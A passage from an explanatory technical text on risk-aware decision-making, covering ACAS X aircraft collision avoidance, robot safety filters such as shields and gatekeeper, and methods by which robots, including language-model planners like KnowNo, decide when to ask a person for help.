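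ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS in some cases. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was slightly safer when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both crews followed its advisories. ACAS Xa also gave advisories in only 85 percent of very close encounters, compared with 97 percent for TCAS. The missing advisories were all in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from their absence.

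The larger gain when one pilot ignores an advisory matters because a pilot did so at Überlingen. An early version of the method assumed that pilots always respond in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out that this can reduce safety when pilots respond differently, and they extend the method to uncertain responses.

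The FAA planned flight tests for August 2013, in which a prototype would fly through twelve kinds of encounter, to see whether it worked on real hardware and whether crews found its advisories acceptable. Such tests can reveal a software fault or a confusing instruction, but twelve scenarios are too few to measure a risk this small, so the safety figures depend on the simulations.

### Approved but not yet in service

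The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation, Maggard (2023) reports that no manufacturer had applied for ACAS Xa certification by then. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported in 2026 that the FAA had still not certified any commercial version.

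ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1. The European Commission (2025) now allows airliners to carry either.

Pressure to adopt ACAS X grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The recommendations of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, include requiring ACAS X on newly built aircraft that the TCAS rules cover (AIN, 2026).

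In November 2026, leaders in Congress announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, Senator Ted Cruz says he aims to pass the bill by the end of the year. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that negotiations over military aircraft continue. An aircraft needs ADS-B In before it can carry ACAS X, though ADS-B In itself doesn't tell pilots how to avoid a collision.

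### Why too many alerts are dangerous

Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations, more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. About half of the recorded US alerts came from aircraft that were deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically, with pilots keeping each other in sight. When two level aircraft approach head-on with that separation, TCAS always issues an alert and ACAS X issues none.

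Many pilots don't follow the advisories. According to The Air Current, the FAA said in 2025 that 65 percent comply with advisories to climb and 70 percent with advisories to descend, and that compliance is much lower near the ground. Nobody has established exactly why, but studies suggest that pilots respond more readily when a system gives fewer nuisance alerts.

At 65 percent compliance, the collision risk in the invented example with an alert at 30 seconds is 0.65 × 0.1 percent + 0.35 × 12.5 percent, or about 4.4 percent, instead of 0.1 percent. With the alert at 20 seconds, it is about 4.5 percent. The timing makes almost no difference because nearly all the risk comes from ignored alerts. If halving the number of alerts raised compliance to 80 percent, the later alert would be clearly safer, with a risk of 2.6 percent.

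This calculation assumes that pilots ignore alerts at random. In practice, a pilot may ignore an alert because they can see the other aircraft passing at a safe distance, so the real loss of safety is probably smaller. Still, interference on one flight can make a collision more likely on another, so the collision avoidance system's designers can't treat severity and interference as separate quantities to reduce, as the rover's designers could. The MDP for a single encounter doesn't track how much a pilot trusts the system, so they have to allow for lost trust when they set the penalty for an alert.

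Neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa gives resolution advisories below 1,000 feet. This prevents them from diverting an aircraft on approach because another is using a parallel runway or waiting on the ground, but it also removes their protection in the airspace where collisions are most likely. The Washington collision happened at about 300 feet. TCAS gave the airliner's crew a traffic alert about 19 seconds before impact but no instruction to climb or descend, and ACAS Xa would not have given one either. A draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026) would have the FAA study whether ACAS Xa can safely give advisories at lower altitudes.

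### Taking control from the pilot

If pilots ignore advisories, one option is to have the aircraft follow them automatically. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* studied this option because pilots often don't respond exactly as TCAS expects, which reduces the system's safety benefit.

*Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management*, by Balachandran and Atkins, describes envelope-aware flight management. The envelope is the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. A monitor checks for signs that the aircraft is about to leave the envelope, and its Markov decision process (MDP) has two actions: do nothing, or switch control between the pilot and an automatic safety controller.

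The main example is takeoff, modeled with 76,800 states. Each state combines the aircraft's speed and distance along the runway, pitch, height, sideways position, heading, thrust, engine health, and who has control. The monitor receives a penalty if the aircraft runs off the runway or strikes its tail on the ground, and a smaller one for taking control unnecessarily.

The weights strongly affect when the monitor intervenes. In the runway-overrun example, the penalty is 100 for an accident and 0.4 for taking control. If each penalty counts once and without discounting, the monitor should intervene whenever this lowers the chance of an accident by more than 0.4 percentage points. In the tail-strike example, the penalties are 10 for an accident and 5 for taking control, so the reduction would have to exceed 50 points. Keeping control against the pilot's wishes adds a penalty of 2.5 per step.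 The monitor takes over to lower the nose, then hands control back immediately, while the tail could still hit the ground.

Balachandran and Atkins also test a version of the monitor that limits the probability of a tail strike to zero. This version keeps control until the danger has passed. The limit is the strictest form of chance constraint, and it means the designers don't have to adjust weights until the behaviour looks right.

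They applied the original version to a real accident. In March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 in Melbourne entered a takeoff weight 100 tonnes too low, so the engines produced too little thrust. The aircraft ran past the end of the runway and struck its tail before taking off. In the simulation, the monitor detects that the aircraft is too slow for its position on the runway, takes control, and stops it before the runway ends.

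The simulation shows how an override could work, but it can't show that the monitor makes flying safer overall. Balachandran and Atkins built their model so that dangerous states were more likely under the pilot than under the controller, and they acknowledge that this may not always hold. They also assume that every sensor works, but a faulty speed reading could lead the monitor to abort a good takeoff. With ACAS X, by contrast, pilots can still reject a bad advisory.

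### Why the method suits this problem

ACAS X benefits from an unusually narrow problem. An encounter lasts about a minute, the airliner version gives only vertical instructions, and physics limits where each aircraft can go next. Most aircraft carry transponders that report their altitude. Engineers also have millions of hours of radar records for estimating probabilities, whereas the designers of a Mars rover have a handful of earlier missions.

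The method performs worse where the model leaves something out. In the 2012 results, ACAS X gave over a third more alerts than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, because its designers hadn't modelled those approaches. They later built a separate table for parallel approaches. The system also can't warn a crew about an aircraft it doesn't detect, whatever table it uses. Maggard describes a 2006 collision in Brazil in which one crew had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were off, so neither aircraft received a warning.

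Like the rover's combined model, the table multiplies in size with each added variable. Tracking a second intruder's altitude and vertical speed, with 30 possible values for each, would increase it from 10 million states to 9 billion. Balachandran and Atkins kept their takeoff model small by dividing speed and runway position into 16 regions and assuming good weather and a clear runway. They propose a separate MDP for each phase of flight.

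Even in this narrow domain, the probabilities can go out of date. EUROCONTROL's simulated encounters reflect European traffic from 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018, and include no explicit model of future operations. EUROCONTROL therefore recommends monitoring ACAS Xa in service, where new procedures may produce encounters missing from the simulations.

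## Robots with a safety filter: allowing only actions that leave a way back

ACAS X can look up its advisories in a table because an encounter between aircraft is short and offers few choices. A robot crossing a warehouse or a forest meets too many situations for such a table. Its planner is often a large search program or a neural network, and engineers cannot check everything it might do. A safety filter is a smaller, trusted component that either allows the action the planner proposes or replaces it. The filter operates at the meta level because it judges whether the planner's choice is safe enough, rather than searching for the best action.

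The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, well-tested controller stands by as the fallback. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Suppose the fallback can rescue a balancing robot from any lean of up to 10 degrees, and the lean can grow by at most 2 degrees between checks. The module must switch at 8 degrees, because a lean of 9 could reach 11 before the next check.

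Agrawal (2025), in *Architectures for Safe Autonomy*, compares this kind of protection to the safety brake that Elisha Otis built into lifts in the 1850s. If the cable breaks, a spring grips the shaft, so passengers don't have to trust the cable. A robot's backup controller may never run. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), who tested a filter on two small drones, describe it as a certificate that the system can still reach safety.

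### Shielding: the risk that remains if the robot does its best

A shield for an MDP needs a list of unsafe states and a number of steps to look ahead. For each action, it calculates the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state that the robot could achieve after taking that action:

risk of action a in state s = Σ P(s, a, s′) × lowest risk from s′

P is the probability that the action leads from s to s′. The lowest risk from s′ is the risk under the safest possible policy from there on, so the shield blocks an action only if the risk would be too high even under that policy.

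In this invented example, a warehouse robot approaches a crossing, and there is a 5 percent chance that a forklift pulls out. If it does, the robot's best manoeuvre fails 40 percent of the time at full speed, 8 percent if the robot has slowed down, and 2 percent if it has stopped. The risk at full speed is therefore 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 percent. On an oily floor, these failure rates rise to 100, 60 and 40 percent, because the robot slides into the crossing even when it brakes.

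| Action | Risk on a dry floor | Risk on an oily floor |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Slow down | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Stop | 0.1% | 2.0% |

An absolute shield permits every action whose risk is at or below a fixed limit. With a limit of 1 percent, the robot may slow down or stop on the dry floor, but the shield blocks every action on the oily floor. A relative shield permits actions whose risk is close to that of the safest available action, for example at most twice as high. It allows only stopping on the dry floor, where slowing down is four times as risky, but allows both on the oily floor. The relative shield is thus stricter than the absolute one where the robot is fairly safe and more lenient where it is in danger.

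Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove what an absolute shield guarantees. If the limit is λ and the robot always takes permitted actions, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within n′ steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′

With a limit of 1 percent, this gives 26 percent over 30 steps and 63 percent over 100. The guarantee is weak because the shield applies a chance constraint to each action separately, so the allowed risks add up, as they did for the hospital robot that passed a thousand doors. Scarbro and colleagues also show that no better general bound exists, since a system whose only action carries a risk of exactly λ reaches this one. Looking further ahead can help a particular robot but doesn't improve the general bound.

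The proof requires that the robot start in a state where the shield permits some action, perceive its state perfectly, and never get stuck in a state where every action is above the limit. A limited lookahead can cause the robot to get stuck. A shield that checks five steps ahead may let the robot into a dead end whose danger lies six steps away, then permit no action one step later, when the danger is within range. Scarbro and colleagues construct an example in which a shielded robot is almost certain to get stuck. A relative shield always permits at least the safest action, so the robot never gets stuck, but the shield can't offer the same guarantee because the safest action may still be very dangerous.

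### gatekeeper: keep the last plan that ends safely

A shield needs probabilities for a manageable number of states, which a drone flying through smoke doesn't have. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, check whole trajectories instead. Their algorithm sits between the planner and the controller that moves the machine. Each time new sensor information arrives, it does the following:

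1. It simulates the robot following the planner's route for some time and then switching to a fallback.
2. It accepts this candidate if the robot stays inside the area it knows to be safe and ends in a set of states where the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely.
3. It tries several switching times and commits to the valid candidate with the latest switch. If none is valid, the robot continues on the trajectory it committed to earlier.

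The safety proof depends on the last rule. The robot starts with a committed trajectory that is safe for all future time. Each update either keeps this trajectory or replaces it with another safe one, so the robot always has a safe trajectory to follow. The algorithm only has to simulate a few seconds, because the fallback keeps the robot safe after that.

For example, a robot driving at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to brake to a halt. If it can see 5 metres of clear floor, it can commit to driving for 3 metres, or 1.5 seconds, and then braking. Half a second later it has moved 1 metre. If it again sees 5 metres of clear floor, it commits to a new trajectory that brakes later. It brakes only if it stops seeing more clear floor ahead. If the camera fails, the robot brakes as already planned.

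Agrawal and colleagues simulated a helicopter tracing the edge of a spreading wildfire with an initial perimeter of 16 kilometres. The planner's target was to fly at 15 metres per second, 100 metres from the fire. The fallback was to fly directly away from the fire, faster than it could spread. The researchers compared gatekeeper with a backup filter, which blends the planner's commands with the fallback's, and with *FASTER* (2019), a planner that explores unknown space but always keeps a safe trajectory in known space.

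| Method | Closest distance to the fire | Average distance | Average speed | Median computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 32 m inside it | 98 m | 15.1 m/s | 27 ms |
| FASTER | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s | 79 ms |
| Backup filter | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s | 0.9 ms |
| gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s | 3.4 ms |

On its own, the planner entered the unsafe area three times. The other three methods stayed safe, but FASTER got trapped in a pocket of the fire, and the backup filter flew slowly and far from the edge it was supposed to map. Each run of the backup filter takes little computing time, but it runs 20 times as often as gatekeeper, so it uses about five times as much computing time overall. gatekeeper's 3.4 milliseconds are probably in addition to the planner's 27, since gatekeeper checks routes that the planner has already produced.

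The comparison covers one simulated mission, so it shows how the methods differ but not how often each would fail. Agrawal and colleagues add physical experiments in the final version of their paper, using a drone that detects obstacles as it flies. *FASTER* also reports physical flights at up to 3.6 metres per second.

Wind complicates the check because it pushes the robot off the trajectory it is following. Leaving exactly enough room for the largest drift keeps the robot safe but can cause a deadlock. The next candidate trajectory starts from the drifted position and needs the same room around it, which may overlap the danger zone. The algorithm then rejects every candidate, and the robot stays on its fallback permanently. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by requiring a wider margin at each check, which leaves room for a new trajectory after the robot has drifted.

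### When the robot may be wrong about where it is

Both methods start from the robot's estimate of its surroundings. *gatekeeper* assumes that the perception system never marks a dangerous place as safe. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) assumes that sensors work perfectly within their range, and leaves noisy sensors to later work.

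Scarbro and colleagues drop this assumption for shields. Their perception network takes a camera image and returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Conformal prediction uses the network's errors on earlier images to determine how large the sets must be to contain the true state at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. The shield then permits only actions that it would permit in every state in the set.

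The case study is an aircraft that steers along the centre line of a taxiway. The model has five sideways positions and three headings, which makes 15 states, and the aircraft can steer left, go straight or steer right. The aircraft makes the commanded movement 90 percent of the time and each of the other two 5 percent of the time. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The table shows the probability of failure on the next step for three of the states, calculated from these rules.

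| Possible state | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the centre line, pointing left | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Far left, pointing left | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Far left, pointing right | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Suppose the limit is 20 percent and the shield checks only one step ahead. If the set contains the first two states, the shield permits only steering right, which is acceptable in both. Going straight would be acceptable from the centre line, but from the far left it would probably take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the image is also consistent with the aircraft being far left and pointing right, no action is acceptable in all three states, so the shield permits none.

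Conformal prediction guarantees how often the set contains the true state, provided that new images come from the same distribution as those used to choose the set's size. Scarbro and colleagues collected those images by placing the aircraft at random on the taxiway. The shield changes which actions the aircraft takes, and therefore which images it sees, so the guarantee may not hold when the shield is running. The researchers propose collecting new images with the shield running and repeating the procedure, but leave this to future work, along with any bound on the overall probability of failure.

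Even if the stated rate holds for each image, errors can add up over a whole run. If errors were independent, sets that were each right 95 percent of the time would all be right in 21 percent of 30-step runs, and sets that were each right 99.5 percent of the time would all be right in 86 percent. A wrong set doesn't necessarily cause a failure, because the action may be safe anyway.

The researchers simulated a small wheeled robot instead of the aircraft and collected 5,500 images. They used 60 percent to train the network, 10 percent to validate it, 15 percent to choose the size of the sets and 15 percent to test it. They tried rates of 95, 99 and 99.5 percent and risk limits of 10, 20 and 30 percent, on runs of up to 30 steps. They compared the results with those of an ordinary shield that uses the network's single best estimate.

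The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of failure. At a rate of 95 percent, the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed the run more often than with the ordinary shield. At 99 and 99.5 percent, failures fell further, but the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield. Part of the drop in failures at these settings occurs because a stuck aircraft ends its run early and can no longer leave the taxiway.

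Scarbro and colleagues calculated these probabilities from a model that draws a new set at each step, based only on the aircraft's true state. The model treats repeated errors in the same state as independent, as the hospital robot did with two checks from one camera, so the real failure rate could be higher. The method also needs much more computation as the number of states grows, since even 15 states have more than 32,000 possible sets. The researchers suggest calculating the shield's answer only for the sets that come up during operation.

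### Permissiveness: what the robot can still do

Permissiveness is how much useful behaviour a filter leaves possible, and designers can require it alongside safety. In the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), developed at the French laboratory LAAS, software searches for rules that meet both requirements by keeping the robot out of dangerous states while still permitting useful behaviour.

Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, reports that the search for such rules often fails because the only safe rules restrict the robot so much that it can no longer do its job. In one of her cases, a factory robot with an arm on a moving platform must not extend the arm while the platform is above a maximum speed. SMOF found rules that were safe but not permissive when the monitor could only brake, and rules that were both safe and permissive when the monitor had a second kind of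 intervention.

The interventions available to a monitor affect how fast a robot can safely drive. Suppose a robot's arm can extend faster than its platform can slow down. A monitor that can only brake must keep the platform slow all the time, in case the arm moves. If the monitor can also hold the arm in place, the platform can drive fast with the arm folded.

Masson adds three aids for designers whose search has failed. The first identifies which useful behaviour the rules prevent. The second lets the designer replace the general requirement with a list of functions that the robot must keep, which makes the search easier because the robot may lose behaviour it doesn't need. The third suggests new interventions. All of this happens before the robot starts work, so the designer can decide without time pressure which losses are acceptable.

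### Do filters make robots freeze?

Critics say that safety filters produce what roboticists call "freezing robots", which stop because every option looks dangerous. The taxiing aircraft supports this criticism, as does the helicopter that its backup filter kept far from the fire. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, identify one cause. Many filters intervene if the robot couldn't switch to its fallback almost immediately, even when the planner's own route would remain safe.

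They compared gatekeeper with two such filters in simulation. Model predictive shielding permits the planner's action only if the robot could safely switch to the fallback at the next update. A backup control barrier function changes the planner's command as little as possible while keeping the fallback available. In one test, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to hide in a side pocket or, after reaching the goal, to stay there. In the other test, a car had to continue along a clear highway lane, and its fallback was to move to an empty lane farther across.

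| Filter | Hallway steps left to the planner | Reached the goal in the hallway | Highway steps left to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The two other filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot also sheltered there once, but the filter then checked switching times up to 10 seconds ahead. It found that the robot could reach the goal and be safe there, even though the robot could not have returned to the pocket from every point on the way. On the highway, all three cars reached the goal, but the cars using the other two filters changed lanes unnecessarily.

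Kim and colleagues work in the laboratory that developed gatekeeper, and their figures are averages over only five trials, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper leaves the planner in control in every state where model predictive shielding does, because gatekeeper tries the same early switch along with later ones. The advantage can disappear if gatekeeper looks only a short time ahead or tries too few switching times.

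Switching later makes the robot depend on a much longer prediction of the obstacle's movement. In the hallway, gatekeeper's approved trajectories followed the planner for an average of 6 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for model predictive shielding. If the obstacle sped up unexpectedly, the robot could be in the open with no way back. The extra freedom is therefore easier to justify when the obstacle is predictable, such as an automated cart on a fixed schedule, than when it is a child.

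A better fallback can also reduce over-caution. With a second pocket halfway along the hallway, the robot could make more progress even under a strict filter, because it would always be closer to shelter. The fallback's quality also affects task performance, and *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) derives limits on how far gatekeeper's trajectories can fall short of the best possible ones.

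Relative limits also keep a robot moving, but like the hospital robot's lexicographic rule, they don't indicate when every option is dangerous. A designer could apply the absolute limit first and, if no action met it, have the robot take the safest one and alert a person. The robot would then never freeze for lack of a permitted action, but the guarantee would no longer hold once the robot had exceeded the limit.

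### Adjusting caution to observed errors

A filter can also become more or less cautious as it learns how well its predictions hold up. Lekeufack and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Conformal Decision Theory*. Their method controls the robot's decisions directly, without first building a set of possible states. A single setting determines how boldly the robot acts, and the method updates it after each step:

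new setting = old setting + η × (ε − loss)

The loss measures what went wrong on that step, ε is the average loss the designer will accept, and η determines how fast the setting changes. Suppose the loss is 1 when the warehouse robot comes within half a metre of a person and 0 otherwise, with ε = 0.02 and η = 0.1. A step without a near miss raises the setting by 0.002, and a near miss lowers it by 0.098. One near miss therefore cancels the increases from 49 other steps, which matches the target of one near miss in 50 steps.

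Adding up all the changes over T steps gives

average loss = ε + (first setting − last setting) / (η × T)

If the setting never falls more than 1 below its starting value, the average loss over 1,000 steps is at most 0.02 + 1/100 = 0.03. The excess over the 0.02 target shrinks as the robot keeps working. This guarantee holds even if people start behaving differently halfway through, whereas the conformal shield's guarantee holds only if new images resemble the old ones. But it requires that a sufficiently cautious setting prevents near misses. If people walk up to the robot even when it stands still, the setting keeps falling and the average loss may never reach the target.

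The method suits frequent, minor errors that the robot can detect. It would be poorly suited to preventing fatal collisions, because it becomes more cautious only after an error and its guarantee applies only to an average. A designer could use it to set the robot's usual distance from people and use a separate filter with a fixed limit to prevent collisions.

### What the guarantees depend on

All these filters rely on a model of how the machine and its surroundings behave. Shields need the probability of each outcome. gatekeeper instead needs limits on disturbances, such as the strongest wind, and on how fast hazards can move. In the wildfire simulation, Agrawal and colleagues assumed a known maximum rate of spread for the fire. If a real fire exceeded that rate, a helicopter trajectory that had passed the check could still lead into the flames. Agrawal lists handling random events as an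 unsolved problem.

The filter also has to detect the hazard. Masson describes a security robot that drove into a toddler in a California shopping centre in 2016. The child had fallen to the ground, and the robot did not detect him. A filter using the same sensor data would have treated the path as clear and let the robot continue. A conformal shield would have helped only if its set of possible states had included a child on the floor.

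Finally, the fallback has to work in the situation where the robot needs it. The helicopter's fallback works only if the helicopter can outrun the fire and has somewhere to go. Kim and colleagues point out that a poor fallback also makes a filter more restrictive, because the robot can recover from fewer places. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that the taxiing aircraft could halt, take another reading or alert a human operator when it gets stuck, but they don't test any of these responses.

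## Robots that ask a person before they act

A robot that finds every option blocked can stop and ask somebody for help, but by then it may be standing in the middle of a crossing. It can also ask earlier, while it still has the option to act, check with its own sensors or refuse. Asking a person is another kind of check, which takes the person's time as well as the robot's. Its reliability depends on how carefully the person looks.

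### When a question is worth asking

Take the hospital robot with the loaded cart again. Going through the door adds 10 to its score, an injury subtracts 1,000, and somebody is behind the door with probability p. This time the robot can message a nurse on the other side. Suppose the delay costs 2 and the nurse's time costs 3. If someone is there, the nurse stops the robot 90 percent of the time. If nobody is there, the nurse wrongly stops it 5 percent of the time. Asking is better than acting at once when

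0.9 × p × 990 > 2 + 3 + 0.05 × (1 − p) × 10

The left side is the expected harm that asking avoids. It uses 990 because a robot that stops also gives up the 10 for the delivery. The right side adds up the delay, the nurse's time and the deliveries lost to false alarms. The robot should ask when p is between about 0.6 and 4.1 percent. Above that range, it should refuse without asking, because the nurse misses one person in ten.

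*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a robot that has just failed at a task. The robot can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or ask a person one question first. The expected cost of asking is

cost of the question + P(right answer) × cost of a repair + P(unhelpful answer) × expected cost of acting alone + P(wrong answer) × (cost of a repair + cost of a mistake)

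In the paper's example, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40 percent of the time should ask, because its expected cost is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80 percent accuracy it should act, because the expected cost is 4.8 if it asks and 3.0 if it acts. These figures are consistent with costs of 3 for a question, 1 for a repair and another 10 for a mistake, and with answers that are right 80 percent of the time, unhelpful 15 percent and wrong 5 percent.

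With those values, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than 59 percent accurate. If the penalty for asking is 1, the threshold rises to 82 percent, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask. Less reliable answers lower the threshold. If 20 percent of them were wrong and only 65 percent right, it would fall from 59 to about 41 percent.

This calculation uses the robot's own accuracy. A better program might diagnose the same fault from the same data, but a robot without that program should still ask a person.

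A robot rarely knows these probabilities in advance. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a navigating robot to estimate them indirectly. The robot uses its movement, its exploration progress and a map of its immediate surroundings to predict the outcome of carrying on alone and the outcome of getting help. It should ask only when help is likely to improve the outcome, so a stuck robot shouldn't ask if a person couldn't free it either.

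### Learning how much autonomy a person will allow

A robot can involve a person in ways other than asking a question. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that chooses a level of autonomy along with each action.

| Level | Who does what | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The person performs the action | None |
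| 1, verified | The robot asks for approval, then acts | Approval or disapproval |
| 2, supervised | The robot acts while a person watches | An override, or none |
| 3, unsupervised | The robot acts alone | None |

Designers give the robot an autonomy profile, which lists the levels of autonomy it may use for each action in each state. The robot also keeps a feedback profile, its estimate of how likely the person is to approve, disapprove or override. It updates this estimate after every response.

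Planning then works as in an ordinary MDP, except that the person's likely response affects what happens next. At level 1, the probability that action a leads from state s to a different state s′ is

P(approval) × T(s, a, s′)

where T is the usual transition probability. If the person disapproves, the robot stays where it is. The planner minimises a total that includes the cost of the action, the cost of operating at the chosen level and the cost to the person.

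Basich and colleagues define the robot's competence for an action as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected total cost, if the robot knew the person's true response probabilities:

competence(s, a) = the level l that minimises q(s, a, l)

Here q is the expected cost of taking action a at level l and planning as well as possible afterwards. Competence in this sense depends on both the robot and the person, so a capable robot has low competence if a distrustful supervisor would keep overriding it. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) instead bases competence on the machine's assessment of its own knowledge and abilities, and calls this assessment a form of meta-reasoning.

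Under a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration, a robot must get a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy outside its autonomy profile, the set of levels it is currently allowed to use. They prove that the robot eventually uses the best level in every situation if the person's feedback follows a fixed pattern, the robot keeps returning to every situation, and the person permits each step up to the best level.

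They tested the design on a simulated delivery robot that crosses a campus with busy crosswalks and coloured doors. The colours show which doors the robot can open, but their meanings differ between buildings, so the robot has to learn them from feedback. The table gives the share of actions at each level when the robot repeated one delivery.

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
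|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Robot asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Person supervises | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By episode 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, the robot used the best level in almost every state it could still reach. When each delivery was random, it needed about 375 pieces of feedback and 450 episodes, but it then chose well across nearly the whole campus.

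The robot stops asking for approval because it learns to predict the answers. Asking has no value when the answer is predictable, as with any other check that can't change the decision. In these experiments, asking mainly trains the robot, so its later safety depends on how good the early answers were.

Asking can also be unsafe. In a second simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It could request approval before pulling out, but once in the lane it couldn't safely stop and wait for a reply. There it had to either hand over control or rely on a supervisor who could take over.

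Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, extended the tests to a car navigating a simulated map of Amherst, Massachusetts. They varied the supervisor's consistency, or how often their feedback followed a fixed rule instead of being random. In all cases, the car learned the best level for every state it could reach, but it needed roughly twice as much feedback at 80 percent consistency as at 90 or 100 percent. A supervisor who started at 60 percent and improved after each trip did little worse than a reliable one.

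Feedback can look random when the robot's model leaves out the reason for it, such as when a supervisor lets a robot open push doors but not pull doors and the robot can't tell them apart. The 2022 article therefore adds a method that finds situations where the robot predicts feedback badly and searches its unused data for a feature that explains the difference. In the overtaking test, this brought the car to the best level in all or nearly all the states it visited, for three simulated supervisors, with fewer than 50 pieces of feedback each.

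All the feedback in both papers' experiments came from programmed rules. But the 2022 article also includes override records from two safety drivers in a real prototype, who evidently intervened for different reasons. One feature's correlation with one kind of override was −0.15 for the first driver and 0.26 for the second. A robot that had learned from one driver would therefore have predicted the other's overrides badly.

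### KnowNo: act if one option is left, otherwise ask

Competence-aware robots learn from one person's reactions over many trips. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method developed at Princeton and Google DeepMind. KnowNo instead decides when to ask from a set of examples that people label in advance.

A user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each option's letter serves as that option's confidence score. Conformal prediction, the method the conformal shield applied to camera images, keeps the options whose confidence is high enough. If only one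 option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The calibration step sets the threshold. Suppose the designers have 400 labelled examples and accept an error rate of 15 percent:

1. For each example, they subtract the model's confidence in the right option from 1. A high score means that the model gave the right option little confidence.
2. They sort the 400 scores from smallest to largest.
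3. They multiply 401 by 0.85, which gives 340.85, round up, and take the 341st smallest score.
4. If that score is, say, 0.92, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.25, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.04, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

The rule works because the score of a new task from the same source as the examples is equally likely to rank anywhere among their scores. The right option stays in the set in 341 of the 401 possible positions, or 85 percent. This holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, but a worse model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

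The 85 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn, and an unlucky set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold, so that 99 percent of such sets reach the target. With 400 examples, the threshold is roughly the 357th score instead of the 341st. This makes the guarantee stronger, but the robot keeps more options and asks more questions.

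The method needs a further change for tasks with several steps, because errors add up and the robot's actions affect what it sees later, as with the taxiing aircraft. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one example and score it by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right option, so that the guarantee covers the complete task.

The researchers tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75 percent, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 percent. They compared it with Simple Set, a method that adds up the model's confidence scores until they pass a fixed total. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

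| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points in the kitchen and 35 in the sorting test. Most of that gain comes simply from asking, since Simple Set achieved it too. KnowNo's contribution is that it asks fewer questions, though the sorting robot still asked at least once in 92 percent of its 50 trials. The kitchen robot met its target for plans but completed only 76 percent of its tasks, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses.

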